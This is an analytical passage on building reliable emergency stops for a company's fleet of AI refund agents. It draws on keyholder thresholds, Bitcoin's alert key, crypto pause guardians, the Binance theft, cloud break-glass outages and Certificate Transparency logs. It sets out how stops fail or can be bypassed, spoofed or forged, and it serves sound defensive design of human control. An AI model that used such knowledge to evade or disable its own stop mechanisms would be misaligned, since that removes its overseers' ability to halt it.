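The night figures already contradict the assumption of independence, because people in the same city sleep at the same time. Suppose all five keyholders are reachable with probability 0.9 for 16 hours a day and 0.5 for the other eight. Each is then reachable about 77% of the time. With 77%, the formula gives a failure rate of 8.7% for three of five, but the true failure rate averaged over the day is 17%. Moving some keyholders to other time zones would help, unless they all depend on a colleague at headquarters to explain what has gone wrong.

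A shared network has a similar effect. If there is a 2% chance that an outage cuts off all five keyholders at once, the daytime failure rate rises from 0.86% to 2.8%, and adding more keyholders on the same network can't bring it below 2%.

Several keys can also be stolen at once. If all five keyholders work for the same employer, an intruder who takes over the system that manages its staff's computers may be able to use all five keys. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of that would be about 100 times the 0.001% in the table. The employer can also pressure all five at once to sign or to refuse.

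People may fail to act independently even when their keys are separate. Benaloh and colleagues observe that election trustees usually run identical software and often just press the buttons they are told to press. Three keyholders woken at 3 a.m. might do the same, and their approvals would then rest on the judgement of whoever called them. Each keyholder's device should at least show the full command, and the keyholder should have a separate way to check that the emergency is real.

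### Deputies, spare shares and drills

One remedy is to give each keyholder a deputy with a copy of the same key, as some elections do with pairs of trustees. If each of the ten people has a 50% chance of answering at night, at least one member of each pair answers 75% of the time. The chance that fewer than three of the five keys are available then falls from 50% to about 10%. But the chance of a forgery rises from 0.001% to about 0.008%, because there are two copies of each key to steal.

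Giving those ten people different shares works better. With a three-of-ten rule, the failure rate at night is 5.5% and the chance of a forgery is 0.011%. The deputy arrangement is less reliable because a pair counts only once when both members answer. But it also prevents a keyholder and their own deputy from counting as two approvals, which is useful if they work in the same office and might collude.

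Keyholders also leave, and some lose their shares. In a threshold scheme, the remaining holders can give a replacement a new share as long as enough of them are left to sign. IACR's trustees couldn't have done this because they needed all three keys and one was lost.

Holders can also refresh every share without changing the key. In the earlier example, they could add a random line that passes through zero, such as $5x$. The shares 11, 2 and 6 become 3, 12 and 8, and the key is still $2 \times 3 - 12 = -6$, or 7. A thief who stole holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would compute $2 \times 11 - 12 = 10$ instead of 7. But any two *old* shares still give the right key, so the holders have to destroy their old shares and any backups. If someone who resigns keeps a copy of their share, refreshing makes that copy useless only if nobody else's old share leaks.

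None of this helps if nobody notices that a share is missing. With one key lost, a three-of-five rule becomes three of four, and the daytime failure rate rises from 0.86% to 5.2%. IACR discovered its loss only when it tried to count the votes. A monthly drill in which every keyholder signs a test message with their real key would reveal a similar loss within weeks. The message's action field should be set to "test" so that nobody can replay it as a stop command. Some drills should be unannounced and in the middle of the night, because otherwise the company can't know whether its keyholders' chance of answering is closer to 0.9 or 0.5.

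## Cryptocurrency emergency stops: from one alert key to councils

Bitcoin's first emergency system gave several people copies of one private key. Any of them could act alone, so the system would have kept working even if most had lost their copies. But Bitcoin's developers came to see the key as a danger, and in 2018 they published it so that nobody would rely on it again. Later cryptocurrency projects have let guardians, token holders or councils order a stop, and several projects have used this power during large thefts.

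### Bitcoin's alert key

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments, called a blockchain, on many computers, or nodes, that belong to different people. Bitcoin's developers had no direct way to warn those people about a serious bug, so they built an alert system. A keyholder signed a message, and each node checked the signature, displayed the warning and passed it on. In some early versions, an alert could also put a node into a restricted "safe mode".

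The developers' account, *Alert Key and Alert System Vulnerabilities Disclosure*, lists the fields in each alert: an ID number, an expiry time, a priority and a text to display. Each alert also gave the range of software versions it applied to, so the developers could warn only the nodes with a particular bug. Two more fields identified earlier alerts that the new one cancelled.

Nobody knew everyone who had a copy of the key. In CoinDesk's *A Long-Secret Bitcoin Key Is About to Be Revealed*, the developer Bryan Bishop pointed out that an unknown holder could send a malicious alert and let the publicly known holders take the blame. Separate keys would have shown whose key had signed an alert. Bishop's slides for a 2018 talk, *Alert system retirement*, list alternatives including alerts signed by several keyholders and the use of mailing lists and the news.

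Anyone with the alert key could also have used it to shut down nodes across the network, a power that sending warnings didn't require. Nodes kept every valid alert in memory, with no limit on the number. In version 0.12.0 a single alert could be as large as 2 megabytes, so about 4,000 of them would fill 8 gigabytes of memory and crash the node. The developers discovered many of the alert system's flaws only after removing it, when they inspected the old code before publishing the key.

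They removed the system from new versions in 2016 and broadcast a "final alert" to the remaining old nodes in January 2017. It had the highest possible ID number, never expired and carried the message that the key was compromised. It was supposed to block all later alerts, but a node first deleted any stored alert that a new one cancelled, and only then checked whether a remaining alert blocked the new one. An attacker could therefore get past the final alert by sending one that cancelled it. A permanent stop for an AI agent would have the same weakness if the agent carried out a new command before checking whether the stop forbade it.

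Bishop published the key on July 2 in *Alert key disclosure* (2018). Anyone could then sign an alert, so a signature no longer gave it any authority. The developers had delayed publication to warn other cryptocurrencies that had copied Bitcoin's code, some of which used the same key. According to Bitcoin Core's *IRC meeting summary for 2018-06-21* (2018), nobody at the meeting objected to disclosure, though the developer Matt Corallo saw "limited utility" in it.

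By then, fewer than 4% of nodes were still vulnerable. Publishing a stop key is much riskier while machines still accept it. If 40 of the 400 refund agents still accepted an old key when the company published it, anyone could use it to halt those 40.

### Guardians, deposits and councils

Newer blockchains such as Ethereum run smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and release it according to their code. A lending service, for example, can consist of contracts that take deposits and make loans. A thief who finds a bug in the code can withdraw other people's money in a transaction that the blockchain accepts as valid.

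Developers can limit such thefts by building a pause into the contract. The contract stores a "paused" setting and a list of accounts that may change it, and its main functions do not run while the setting is on. The blockchain already checks the signature and serial number of every transaction, so the contract needs no replay protection of its own. All nodes also apply transactions in the same order, so a pause takes effect for every user at once. The refund agents have no shared transaction record, so a stop command might reach 390 of them and miss ten.

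Compound, a lending service, has a "pause guardian" that can pause functions but needs someone else's approval to resume them. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes how other projects have varied this design. At Liqwid, another lender, the core team can halt market processing with a single signature within 5 to 15 minutes if price data fails, while a separate guardian group needs four signatures. The exchange service Curve has an emergency committee that can stop some payouts but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. This limit prevents a hostile committee from trapping customers' money, but it also means the committee cannot use its stop power to keep a thief from withdrawing that money.

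MakerDAO, which issued a currency pegged to the dollar, had a shutdown mechanism with no appointed keyholder. Anyone could deposit the project's tokens, which otherwise served as votes, into a shutdown contract. Once the deposits reached a set total, the system would close permanently and return the collateral behind the currency to its users.

This mechanism relied on cost to prevent false stops. Suppose the threshold were 50,000 tokens at $1,000 each, and depositors could not get their tokens back. Forcing a shutdown would cost $50 million, which would deter a prankster but not someone who stood to make $60 million by betting against the currency. If a crisis cut the token's price to $200, the same shutdown would cost $10 million. MakerDAO, now called Sky, has since deprecated the mechanism. Elem and Talmon cite the risk of malicious shutdowns and the difficulty of unwinding the system,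 and say that no major project has carried out a full shutdown of this kind in a crisis.

Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a security council of 12 members, nine of whom must approve an emergency action. The council used this power after thieves took about $292 million from the project Kelp DAO on April 18, 2026. It moved 30,766 ether, Ethereum's currency, from an address linked to the thieves into a frozen wallet. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the transfer was complete at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on April 20.

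Nine of the twelve council members voted in favour. The council needed only nine approvals, so the count doesn't show whether the other three objected, though Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) treats it as a sign of division. Griff Green, a council member, did say that they had debated the decision for hours.

The council can do more than pause. In October 2026 it froze funds stolen from the exchange Binance by temporarily upgrading one of the network's core contracts, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated article. The upgrade let the council transfer money out of an address without its owner's signature. Returning the money to Binance required a vote by Arbitrum's token holders. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported in December that the vote had passed its threshold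 of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour.

| System | Who approves a stop | What they can stop | What restarting takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin alerts | Any holder of the shared key | Some functions of early nodes, through safe mode | A later alert that cancels the first |
| Compound | The pause guardian | Selected functions | Approval from someone other than the guardian |
| MakerDAO | Token holders whose deposits reach a threshold | The whole currency system | A new system |
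| Arbitrum | Nine of 12 council members | Anything the core contracts control, including one person's funds | A token-holder vote to release frozen funds |

### How long a pause takes

Early pauses were slow. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on financial services that run on smart contracts, found that 87 of 183 victims had a pause function. Only 51 of them used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

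Elem and Talmon found much faster responses in 52 incidents with verified times:

| Who had authority | Incidents | Median time to contain the attack | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council or committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community-wide decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Some of the improvement is probably real, but the two studies measure from different starting points. *SoK* counts from the incident, while Elem and Talmon count from the first credible alert, which leaves out any time when nobody had noticed the theft. They also selected well-documented interventions, so the table is weak evidence about victims who never managed to pause.

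The five cases decided by vote mostly involved recovering money after someone had already contained the attack, so their high success rate doesn't mean that waiting helps. In December 2025, for example, the operators of Gnosis Chain changed the blockchain's rules to recover $9.4 million. This took about 30 days, but the money was already frozen.

Elem and Talmon also propose a formula for choosing between arrangements. For an arrangement $m$, the expected cost is

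$$C(m) = A(m) + \sum_h p_h\big(T(m)\,D_h + B(m)\big).$$

$A(m)$ is the ongoing downside of giving someone the power to intervene, even if they never use it. Each type of attack $h$ has a probability $p_h$ and does damage at a rate $D_h$ until the stop takes effect after time $T(m)$. $B(m)$ is the disruption the stop itself causes.

Suppose a lending service holds $100 million and has a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $1 million a minute. A single keyholder can stop the attack in 30 minutes, and a council can stop it in 75. The council's extra 45 minutes would cost $45 million in an attack, or an average of $2.25 million a year.

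However, the single key is easier to steal. If a thief has a 2% chance of stealing it each year, and it can only trigger a pause that costs $500,000, the average loss is $10,000 a year. If the key can also move all the money, the average loss is $2 million a year, which nearly cancels the benefit of acting faster. A single keyholder therefore looks much safer if the key can only trigger a pause.

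The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, but some attacks take most of the money in one transaction. A pause can then protect only what is left. One alternative is to test each transaction before it runs and reject any that would break a rule the developers wrote in advance. The network Linea adopted such a system in January 2026. A badly written rule would block honest customers, so Elem and Talmon's claim that this design has no false positives "by construction" holds only if the rules are right.

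### Balancer's expired pause and Ronin's stolen keys

Balancer, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, had given some of its pools of money a pause function that expired after a fixed period. Its designers wanted the pools to become unchangeable so that customers would not have to trust whoever could pause them. When thieves attacked in November 2025, the period had ended for the CSPv5 pools, and the team could not stop the theft. The team could still pause the newer CSPv6 pools, and did so after the security company Hypernative detected the attack, containing the loss.

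The same attack hit two versions of the same product, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence that a pause can save money. If an operator key's appointment expired while the refund agents were running, the company would be in the same position as the owners of the older pools. Balancer's next version gave emergency powers to a committee with a limited mandate.

Pausing a service also doesn't remove a thief's access to the keys. In October 2024 thieves used compromised hardware wallets (devices that store keys) to take $50 million from the lender Radiant Capital. The attack began at 15:46 UTC. Radiant's council had paused the service on every affected blockchain by 17:40, but removing the compromised signers took until 22:10.

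In 2022, attackers stole from Ronin, which operated a bridge for moving money between blockchains, after obtaining five of nine validator keys, enough to approve withdrawals. The keys were evidently not stolen independently, so requiring five of them protected Ronin much less than one would expect from the number.

### Bybit's misleading screens

In February 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by getting its keyholders to sign a transaction that the keyholders' screens misdescribed. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

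Such an attack is possible because the signing device signs the data it receives, while the keyholder often relies on a description produced by other software. Anyone who controls that software can display one transaction and send the device another. Adding more keyholders gives little protection if they all see the same false description. The refund company's operators might see "stop agents 1–400" while their devices signed a message that authorized the attacker's key. Few people would take ten minutes to check the message at 3 a.m. while the agents were still paying the wrong customers.

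The device could decode the message and display it on its own screen. Keyholders could also compute the message's hash on separate computers running different software, then compare the results by telephone. If the HSM were also limited to signing stop commands, a deceived operator could cause nothing worse than a false stop.

Short commands make these checks easier. An operator can read "pause everything" on a small screen, but Arbitrum's council had to approve new software to freeze one address. A narrow stop disrupts fewer people but can be much harder for the signers to verify.

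### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had infected an employee's computer through a fake job interview, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). On October 20 they used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over two engineers' devices. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script that started the theft.

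The Business Times' *Binance hackers weaponised feature that makes crypto wallets easier to use* reconstructs the largest part of the theft. At about 8:20 p.m. UTC the thieves submitted a message, with a valid signature from one of Binance's main wallets, that gave their software permission to move the wallet's money. Three and a half minutes later the software took about $2.5 billion in a single transaction. According to FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), the security company Blockaid says its systems raised an alert within two minutes of that transfer and identified the method within 11 minutes.

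Detecting the theft did not give Binance a way to stop it. The company could turn off withdrawals and shut down its wallet services, but the permission was stored on Ethereum and remained valid. Deposits kept arriving in the wallet, where the thieves could take them. They eventually took about $3.6 billion through the permission, including the first $2.5 billion.

Binance would have needed a new signature from the wallet to revoke the permission, and the wallet's key was split between several parties. The Geek's *Как хакеры украли $6,3 млрд в криптовалюте* reports that Binance said it therefore had no single private key it could use to revoke the permission immediately. Splitting the key made it harder to steal but also slowed the emergency response.

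Blockaid initially concluded that the thieves had a copy of the wallet's private key. Binance said it had found no evidence of a leak and that the thieves had instead misused its signing systems, much as intruders apparently did at DigiNotar. Binance knows its own systems best, but it has an interest in how people see the breach. In either case, the signature was valid, so the network had no basis for rejecting it.

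A company whose AI agents can grant permissions to other agents could face the same problem, because shutting down an agent might leave the permissions it granted in force. The company would need a list of those permissions and a way to revoke them without relying on that agent.

Two other companies, Tether and Circle, did better at limiting the loss. They issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar or another currency, and each can decide on its own to block an address. FintecDaily reports that they froze about $2.4 billion within two hours. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports a later estimate by the research firm Elliptic that the two companies and Arbitrum's council had together frozen about 44% of the stolen money. The council's share was small, about $30 million according to *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization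 Risks* (Brooks, 2026).

Restarting took longer than the theft. The Block's *Binance* (2026), which favours the exchange, reports that Binance began reopening withdrawals on November 1. In the first nine and a half hours, customers withdrew $4.65 billion and deposited about $1 billion. An exchange that stops withdrawals therefore needs enough money on hand to cover a large net outflow when it reopens. After a security incident in September, the exchange Bitget took about four days to reopen bitcoin withdrawals and eight to restore everything.

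### Censorship, theft and the money saved

Critics of emergency powers fear both censorship and theft. After Arbitrum's April freeze, some asked how a network could count as decentralized if a council could freeze 30,000 ether.

The censorship concern has some support, because companies also use these powers for purposes other than stopping thieves. In January 2026 Tether blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. The issuer of the WLFI token blacklisted $107 million belonging to the entrepreneur Justin Sun. Either would be a false stop if the issuer lacked good grounds, but a signature cannot show whether the grounds were good. Arbitrum's council said law enforcement had given it information about the thief's identity in April, but outsiders had little way to judge that information.

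Critics who worry about theft have a much stronger case against councils with broad powers, such as Arbitrum's, than against a guardian who can only pause. The attackers at Ronin, Bybit and Binance all exploited signatures that could move money, so those cases don't show that a key limited to pausing is dangerous. But anyone who stole the signatures of nine Arbitrum council members, or tricked them into signing, could take money from any address on the network.

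Defenders point to the money that interventions have saved. Elem and Talmon identify 601 attacks, with losses of $9.6 billion, in which someone could in principle have intervened. Someone did so in 130 cases. They put the total size of those incidents at $7.51 billion, but much of that money was still lost. For the 52 cases with verified details, they estimate that interventions protected about $1.6 billion.

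Even that figure may overstate the benefit, because victims sometimes recover money without a pause. Euler Finance, a lender with no immediate way to intervene, lost $197 million in March 2023 and got funds back by negotiating with the attacker. The Balancer comparison is more convincing, because the pools the team could still pause fared better in the same attack.

Freezing stolen money also works only when somebody controls the currency or the network it is on. Thieves took more than 200,000 ether from Binance, according to UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026), and ether has no issuer that can block an address. Thieves who expect a freeze can try to swap their stablecoins for ether first, so Tether and Circle must freeze the stablecoins before the swap is complete.

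## Cloud outages of 2021 and 2025: emergency access that bypasses normal approval

Binance shared its wallet key among several parties to protect it from theft, and then could not quickly use the key to revoke the thieves' permission. Cloud operators face a similar problem when they require two people to approve a dangerous change. Some therefore keep an emergency route that skips the approval, called break-glass access after fire alarms kept behind glass. The route must work when the normal controls fail, and in several large outages those controls failed along with the systems they controlled.

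### How two-person approval works

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) explains how Google controls changes to live systems. An engineer sends a request to a tool, a colleague approves it, and the tool makes the change. Google calls its version of this approach "Zero Touch" because people no longer log in to the servers directly. The colleague's approval can catch a typing mistake as well as a malicious command.

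Adkins et al. suggest asking for a further approval on a different kind of device, such as a phone, because one intruder may be able to take over both colleagues' computers.

Their break-glass mechanism bypasses the authorization system completely. They advise restricting it to the team that keeps the service running, monitoring every use, and having the team test it regularly. If the mechanism bypasses the checks on who may connect to the network, it should work only from a few physically guarded rooms.

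### Facebook's engineers lose their way in

On October 4, 2021, a Facebook engineer issued a command to measure spare capacity on the network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all of them, according to Facebook (2021). A program that checks such commands should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the program.

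An automatic rule made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop advertising their location to the rest of the internet when they can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when only one site has a bad connection, because users go to another site. But every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so all the DNS servers stopped advertising their location and facebook.com became unreachable, even though the servers were still running.

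Facebook's engineers could not connect through the normal network or the separate one kept for emergencies, and the loss of DNS had broken many of their repair tools, so the company had to send people to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access.

Martinho and Strickx, in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, describe the outage as seen from the network company Cloudflare. The trouble began at about 15:40 UTC, and Facebook had reconnected by 21:28, nearly six hours later. Facebook's staff then brought services back gradually to avoid a surge in traffic and power use. They had practised this by switching off whole regions, but never the entire network.

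Facebook argued that the better daily protection from its security measures was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That argument is reasonable for a social network but less convincing for an emergency stop, which is rarely needed but must work quickly when it is.

### Google's red button

Two weeks before its outage of June 12, 2025, Google added code to Service Control, the program that checks whether customers' requests are authorized and within their quotas. Engineers included a "red button" that could turn the new code off, so Google already had a remedy when the outage began.

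The code crashed if it read a policy with certain blank fields. Google had installed the code region by region, but no policy triggered the fault during that rollout. When a policy with blank fields entered the database, Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds and Service Control crashed everywhere.

According to Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, calls the diagnosis fast. Preparing and distributing the remedy then took three times as long, although the button already existed, and Google did not explain the delay.

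Turning off the code did not end the outage everywhere. In one large region, the restarting programs overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page was also down, so the company posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

### Cloudflare's login failure and faulty kill switch

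Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. On November 18, 2025, a database change doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognize bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software failed.

At first the database sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare (2025) says this led its staff to suspect an attack. An attack seemed more likely because the company's status page, which it hosts elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time.

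The outage also affected Access, the Cloudflare product that checks who may enter an application. People who had already logged in could continue, but most others could not get in. Customers also had trouble reaching their own settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare test for telling people from bots that had failed. At 13:05 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the outage began, staff reduced these problems by routing around the faulty software.

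Cloudflare's plans after the outage included more global kill switches. Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch set off another outage. Engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool, and the change reached every server within seconds. The kill switch correctly skipped the tool's rule, an "execute" rule that runs a second set of rules. But later code still looked for the results of that second set, which did not exist because the rule had been skipped. The error affected sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

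According to Cloudflare's report on the December outage (2025), the staff had followed the written procedure. They had used the kill switch successfully before, but never on an "execute" rule, and the bug had been in the code for years.

The table counts minutes from the start of each outage:

| Outage | Problem noticed | Cause found | Remedy fully rolled out | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Not published | Not published | Not published | About 348, when Facebook reconnected |
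| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 | 10 | 40 | Up to 160 |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 | 129 | 182 | 338 |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 | "Shortly after" the change | 25 | 25 |

The November figures are based on Cloudflare's detailed timeline, which starts at 11:28. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published a month later, puts the main outage at about 130 minutes instead of 182.

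Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still favours kill switches, because every system eventually behaves in ways its engineers did not expect. The refund company could reduce the risk by testing its stop on each kind of agent, including one that is halfway through a payment. In an emergency, it could stop one agent first and, if nothing else broke, stop the other 399 after 30 seconds. That would allow another 30 seconds of wrong refunds, but it might prevent a stop command from crashing the payment system.

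### Does the stop depend on what it stops?

A circular dependency arises when engineers cannot repair or stop a system without using it. *Circular Dependencies Considered Harmful* (2021) uses Facebook's outage to criticize network equipment makers for accepting such designs.

In March 2025 Meta (formerly Facebook) narrowly avoided another long outage. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues explain in *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (2026) that a bug caused a scheduler, which starts and stops programs across many servers, to halt some that should have kept running. One of them stored data that the scheduler needed, so the scheduler failed too. Engineers could then no longer use it to undo a faulty update, as they normally did.

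Meta's engineers used separate recovery tools to start a copy of the scheduler with the faulty code disabled. Meta had installed the update in only one data centre, so it could send users to others in the meantime. The company already had software to look for circular dependencies, but this one had gone undetected.

A controller with the wrong information can also block an emergency action. When a Google data centre in Britain lost mains power in October 2026, its generators did not start, and the batteries could last only about five minutes. Staff tried to switch the supply remotely. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the controller blocked the attempt because it detected voltage on a cable that a worker had disconnected from the building for repairs. The batteries ran out before staff could connect a standby supply.

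For the refund agents, a dependency check could follow a stop command from the first alarm to the restart:

| Step | What the company should ask | Where this went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Will the alarm work if the agents' cloud provider fails? | Customers' monitoring, Google Cloud 2025 |
| Log in | Can the operator get in if the login service is down? | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
| Approve | Does the approval tool share servers or a network with the agents? | Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from repair tools in both outages |
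| Reach the key | Who can open the room at 3 a.m. without the company network? | Slow entry to Facebook's data centres |
| Deliver | Is there a second route that shares no equipment or DNS with the first? | Facebook's normal and emergency networks |
| Verify | Can the agents check the command using only what they have stored? | The controller in Britain relied on a misleading sensor |
| Execute | Has anyone tested this stop on this type of agent? | Cloudflare, December 2025 |
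| Restart | Will the stop also halt the tools needed for a restart? | Meta's scheduler |

A written answer may be out of date, so the company should also test the whole path. Meta (2022) did not trust design documents to reveal every circular dependency, so it built a system called BellJar to test recovery from severe outages. The refund company could run a few test agents, switch off its login service, approval tool and main network, and see whether the operator can still stop the agents.

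### What Cloudflare changed in 2026

Cloudflare acknowledged in its repair plan that, during both outages, its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed. Its break-glass procedures temporarily gave staff extra privileges, but only a handful of people could use them, and the procedures covered few tools.

In 2026 Cloudflare reported in *code orange fail small complete* that it had finished the work. It had created backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. More than 200 people took part in a drill on April 7. Cloudflare did not publish how many gained access or how long it took, so outsiders can't tell how well the new methods would work.

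The company also now rolls out most configuration changes gradually and automatically reverses them if they cause trouble. It did not say whether kill switches are an exception. Rolling out a kill switch gradually could have limited the December outage, but it would also slow an urgent stop.

### Designing break-glass access for a stop

A company can seal a stop key in a numbered bag, as PTI does with its equipment, and keep it near the operator on duty. The agents should already have the matching public key so they can verify the command when every other company system is down. Keeping the key in a distant, well-guarded building would repeat Facebook's problem.

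Another option is to let one person stop the agents without anyone else's approval, while the system immediately alerts several colleagues. They can't veto the stop, but they can investigate and approve a restart if the stop was a mistake. The agents must stop without waiting for confirmation that the alerts arrived, because the outage may have cut off the alert service too.

Emergency access should expire automatically so that nobody keeps extra powers after the incident. The time limit has to allow for a long emergency, since one-hour access would have expired five times during Facebook's outage. The stop should remain in force after the access expires, or the agents might start paying the wrong customers again while the operator is still looking for the fault.

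Each time an operator uses emergency access, someone else should review it, using records the operator can't alter. Publishing the records would make abuse harder to hide. The reviewer should also ask why the normal route failed. If the company punishes operators for honest mistakes, they may hesitate to use emergency access when they should.

Staff also need practice. Meta holds mandatory team drills because large outages are too rare for engineers to learn the tools from experience. After the power failure in Britain, Google had the site's staff practise the revised emergency procedure twice per shift.

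Cloudflare gave more people emergency access, but adding people eventually does more harm than good. At the earlier odds for keyholders at night, going from five people to ten lowers the chance that nobody answers from 3.1% to 0.1%, but raises the yearly chance that a thief gets at least one key from 4.9% to 9.6%. Going to 50 people would barely change the chance that nobody answers, but would raise the yearly chance of a stolen key to 39%.

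### Will attackers simply use the bypass?

If one break-glass key can stop the agents, an attacker has no reason to steal the three keys that normal approval requires. The system is therefore only as secure against a false stop as the bypass is. An attacker could also disable the approval tool and then trick a tired operator into using the bypass.

A break-glass key that can only issue stops, like Compound's pause guardian, limits what an attacker gains from it, and loud alerts make it hard to use secretly. Neither measure protects a company from someone who wants the stop itself, such as an extortionist, because the alerts arrive after the agents have halted.

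Whether the bypass is worthwhile then depends on what each failure costs. Suppose a genuine emergency happens at night once every two years. With the earlier three-of-five rule, the company fails to gather enough keyholders half the time, and the agents lose $10,000 an hour for five hours until morning. The company therefore loses an average of $12,500 a year.

If any one of five people can use a break-glass key, the loss from unanswered calls falls to about $775 a year. The 4.9% risk of theft adds $980 if a false stop costs $20,000. In this invented case, the bypass is better unless a false stop costs more than about $240,000. A false stop might cost a hospital more than that if halting its system endangered patients.

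The argument is weaker for the broad access that Cloudflare's and Facebook's engineers needed. Repairing a network requires the ability to change it, and an attacker with that ability could do far more than cause an outage. A company should therefore keep separate credentials for stopping agents and for making repairs, and can require a second person for repairs once the agents have halted.

Alerts also lose their value if staff use the bypass whenever normal approval is inconvenient. Colleagues who receive an alert every day will probably stop checking whether the emergency is real.

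## Certificate Transparency: public logs for stop and restart commands

A review of emergency access is of little use if an insider who misused a stop key could also edit the records. The web had the same problem with certificates, because a dishonest or hacked certificate authority could secretly sign a false one. In 2013 engineers introduced Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose readers can detect any later deletion or change. A company could log stop and restart commands in the same way, but it would have to decide whether its agents should wait until a command is logged before obeying it.

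### Why certificates go into public logs

After the 2011 break-in, the certificate authority DigiNotar could not list every fraudulent certificate, and the owners of the affected sites had nowhere to look them up. According to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162*, which specifies the second version of Certificate Transparency, a log lets a domain's owner notice a false certificate and have it revoked, though it can't prevent an authority from issuing one. Browsers now reject certificates without proof of logging, so an attacker has to log a fraudulent certificate publicly for browsers to accept it.

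How quickly anyone reacts to an unauthorized certificate depends on who is watching the logs. The fraudulent Google certificates from the September 2026 registry attacks appeared in the logs between September 22 and 27, and the certificate authorities had revoked all 12 by October 1, according to Akamai. The logs also showed unauthorized certificates for other companies' domains, and Google warned those companies. Cloudflare took far longer to react when the certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without permission. The first dated from February 2024, and Cloudflare learned of them around the start of September 2025. Cloudflare admitted in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have caught them earlier.

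The logs were more useful in October 2026, when a researcher proved that he had the private keys of eight certificates that the Indian authority eMudhra used to issue other certificates. Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* reports that Chrome's developers searched the logs and found no certificates made with those keys before browsers blocked them. But two of the eight keys were for signing software, which these logs don't cover, so the search could not rule out all misuse.

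### A log with four entries

A log is a list to which its operator can only add. Suppose the refund company's log holds four commands: a stop ($d_0$), a restart ($d_1$), another stop ($d_2$) and another restart ($d_3$). The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

$$h_i = H(0 \,\|\, d_i), \quad h_{01} = H(1 \,\|\, h_0 \,\|\, h_1), \quad h_{23} = H(1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, h_3), \quad \text{root} = H(1 \,\|\, h_{01} \,\|\, h_{23}).$$

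The symbol $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The leading 0 or 1 prevents an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. This structure is a Merkle tree. The log regularly signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, which produces a *signed tree head*.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the tree. To prove that the log contains the second restart, $d_3$, the company supplies $h_2$ and $h_{01}$. An agent computes $h_3$ from the command it received, combines it with $h_2$ to get $h_{23}$, combines that with $h_{01}$ and checks that the result matches the signed root. The agent doesn't need to see the other three commands.

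Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A log with a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. One of Let's Encrypt's logs closed in May 2026 with 144,660,325 entries. A proof for that log takes at most 28 hashes, or 896 bytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose an auditor saved the root $H(1 \,\|\, h_{01} \,\|\, h_2)$ when the log had three entries. After the operator adds a fourth entry, the log supplies $h_{01}$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If the company had deleted or reworded the first stop, $h_{01}$ would be different and the recomputed old root would not match the saved one.

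### Showing different histories to different readers

These proofs don't reveal whether everyone is looking at the same tree. The company could show its agents a log whose fourth entry is the restart and show the auditor one whose fourth entry is a harmless test. Both trees extend the same first three entries, both heads carry valid signatures, and the company can keep extending both. This is a split-view attack, and neither the agents nor the auditor can detect it alone. Laurie and colleagues leave it unsolved and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

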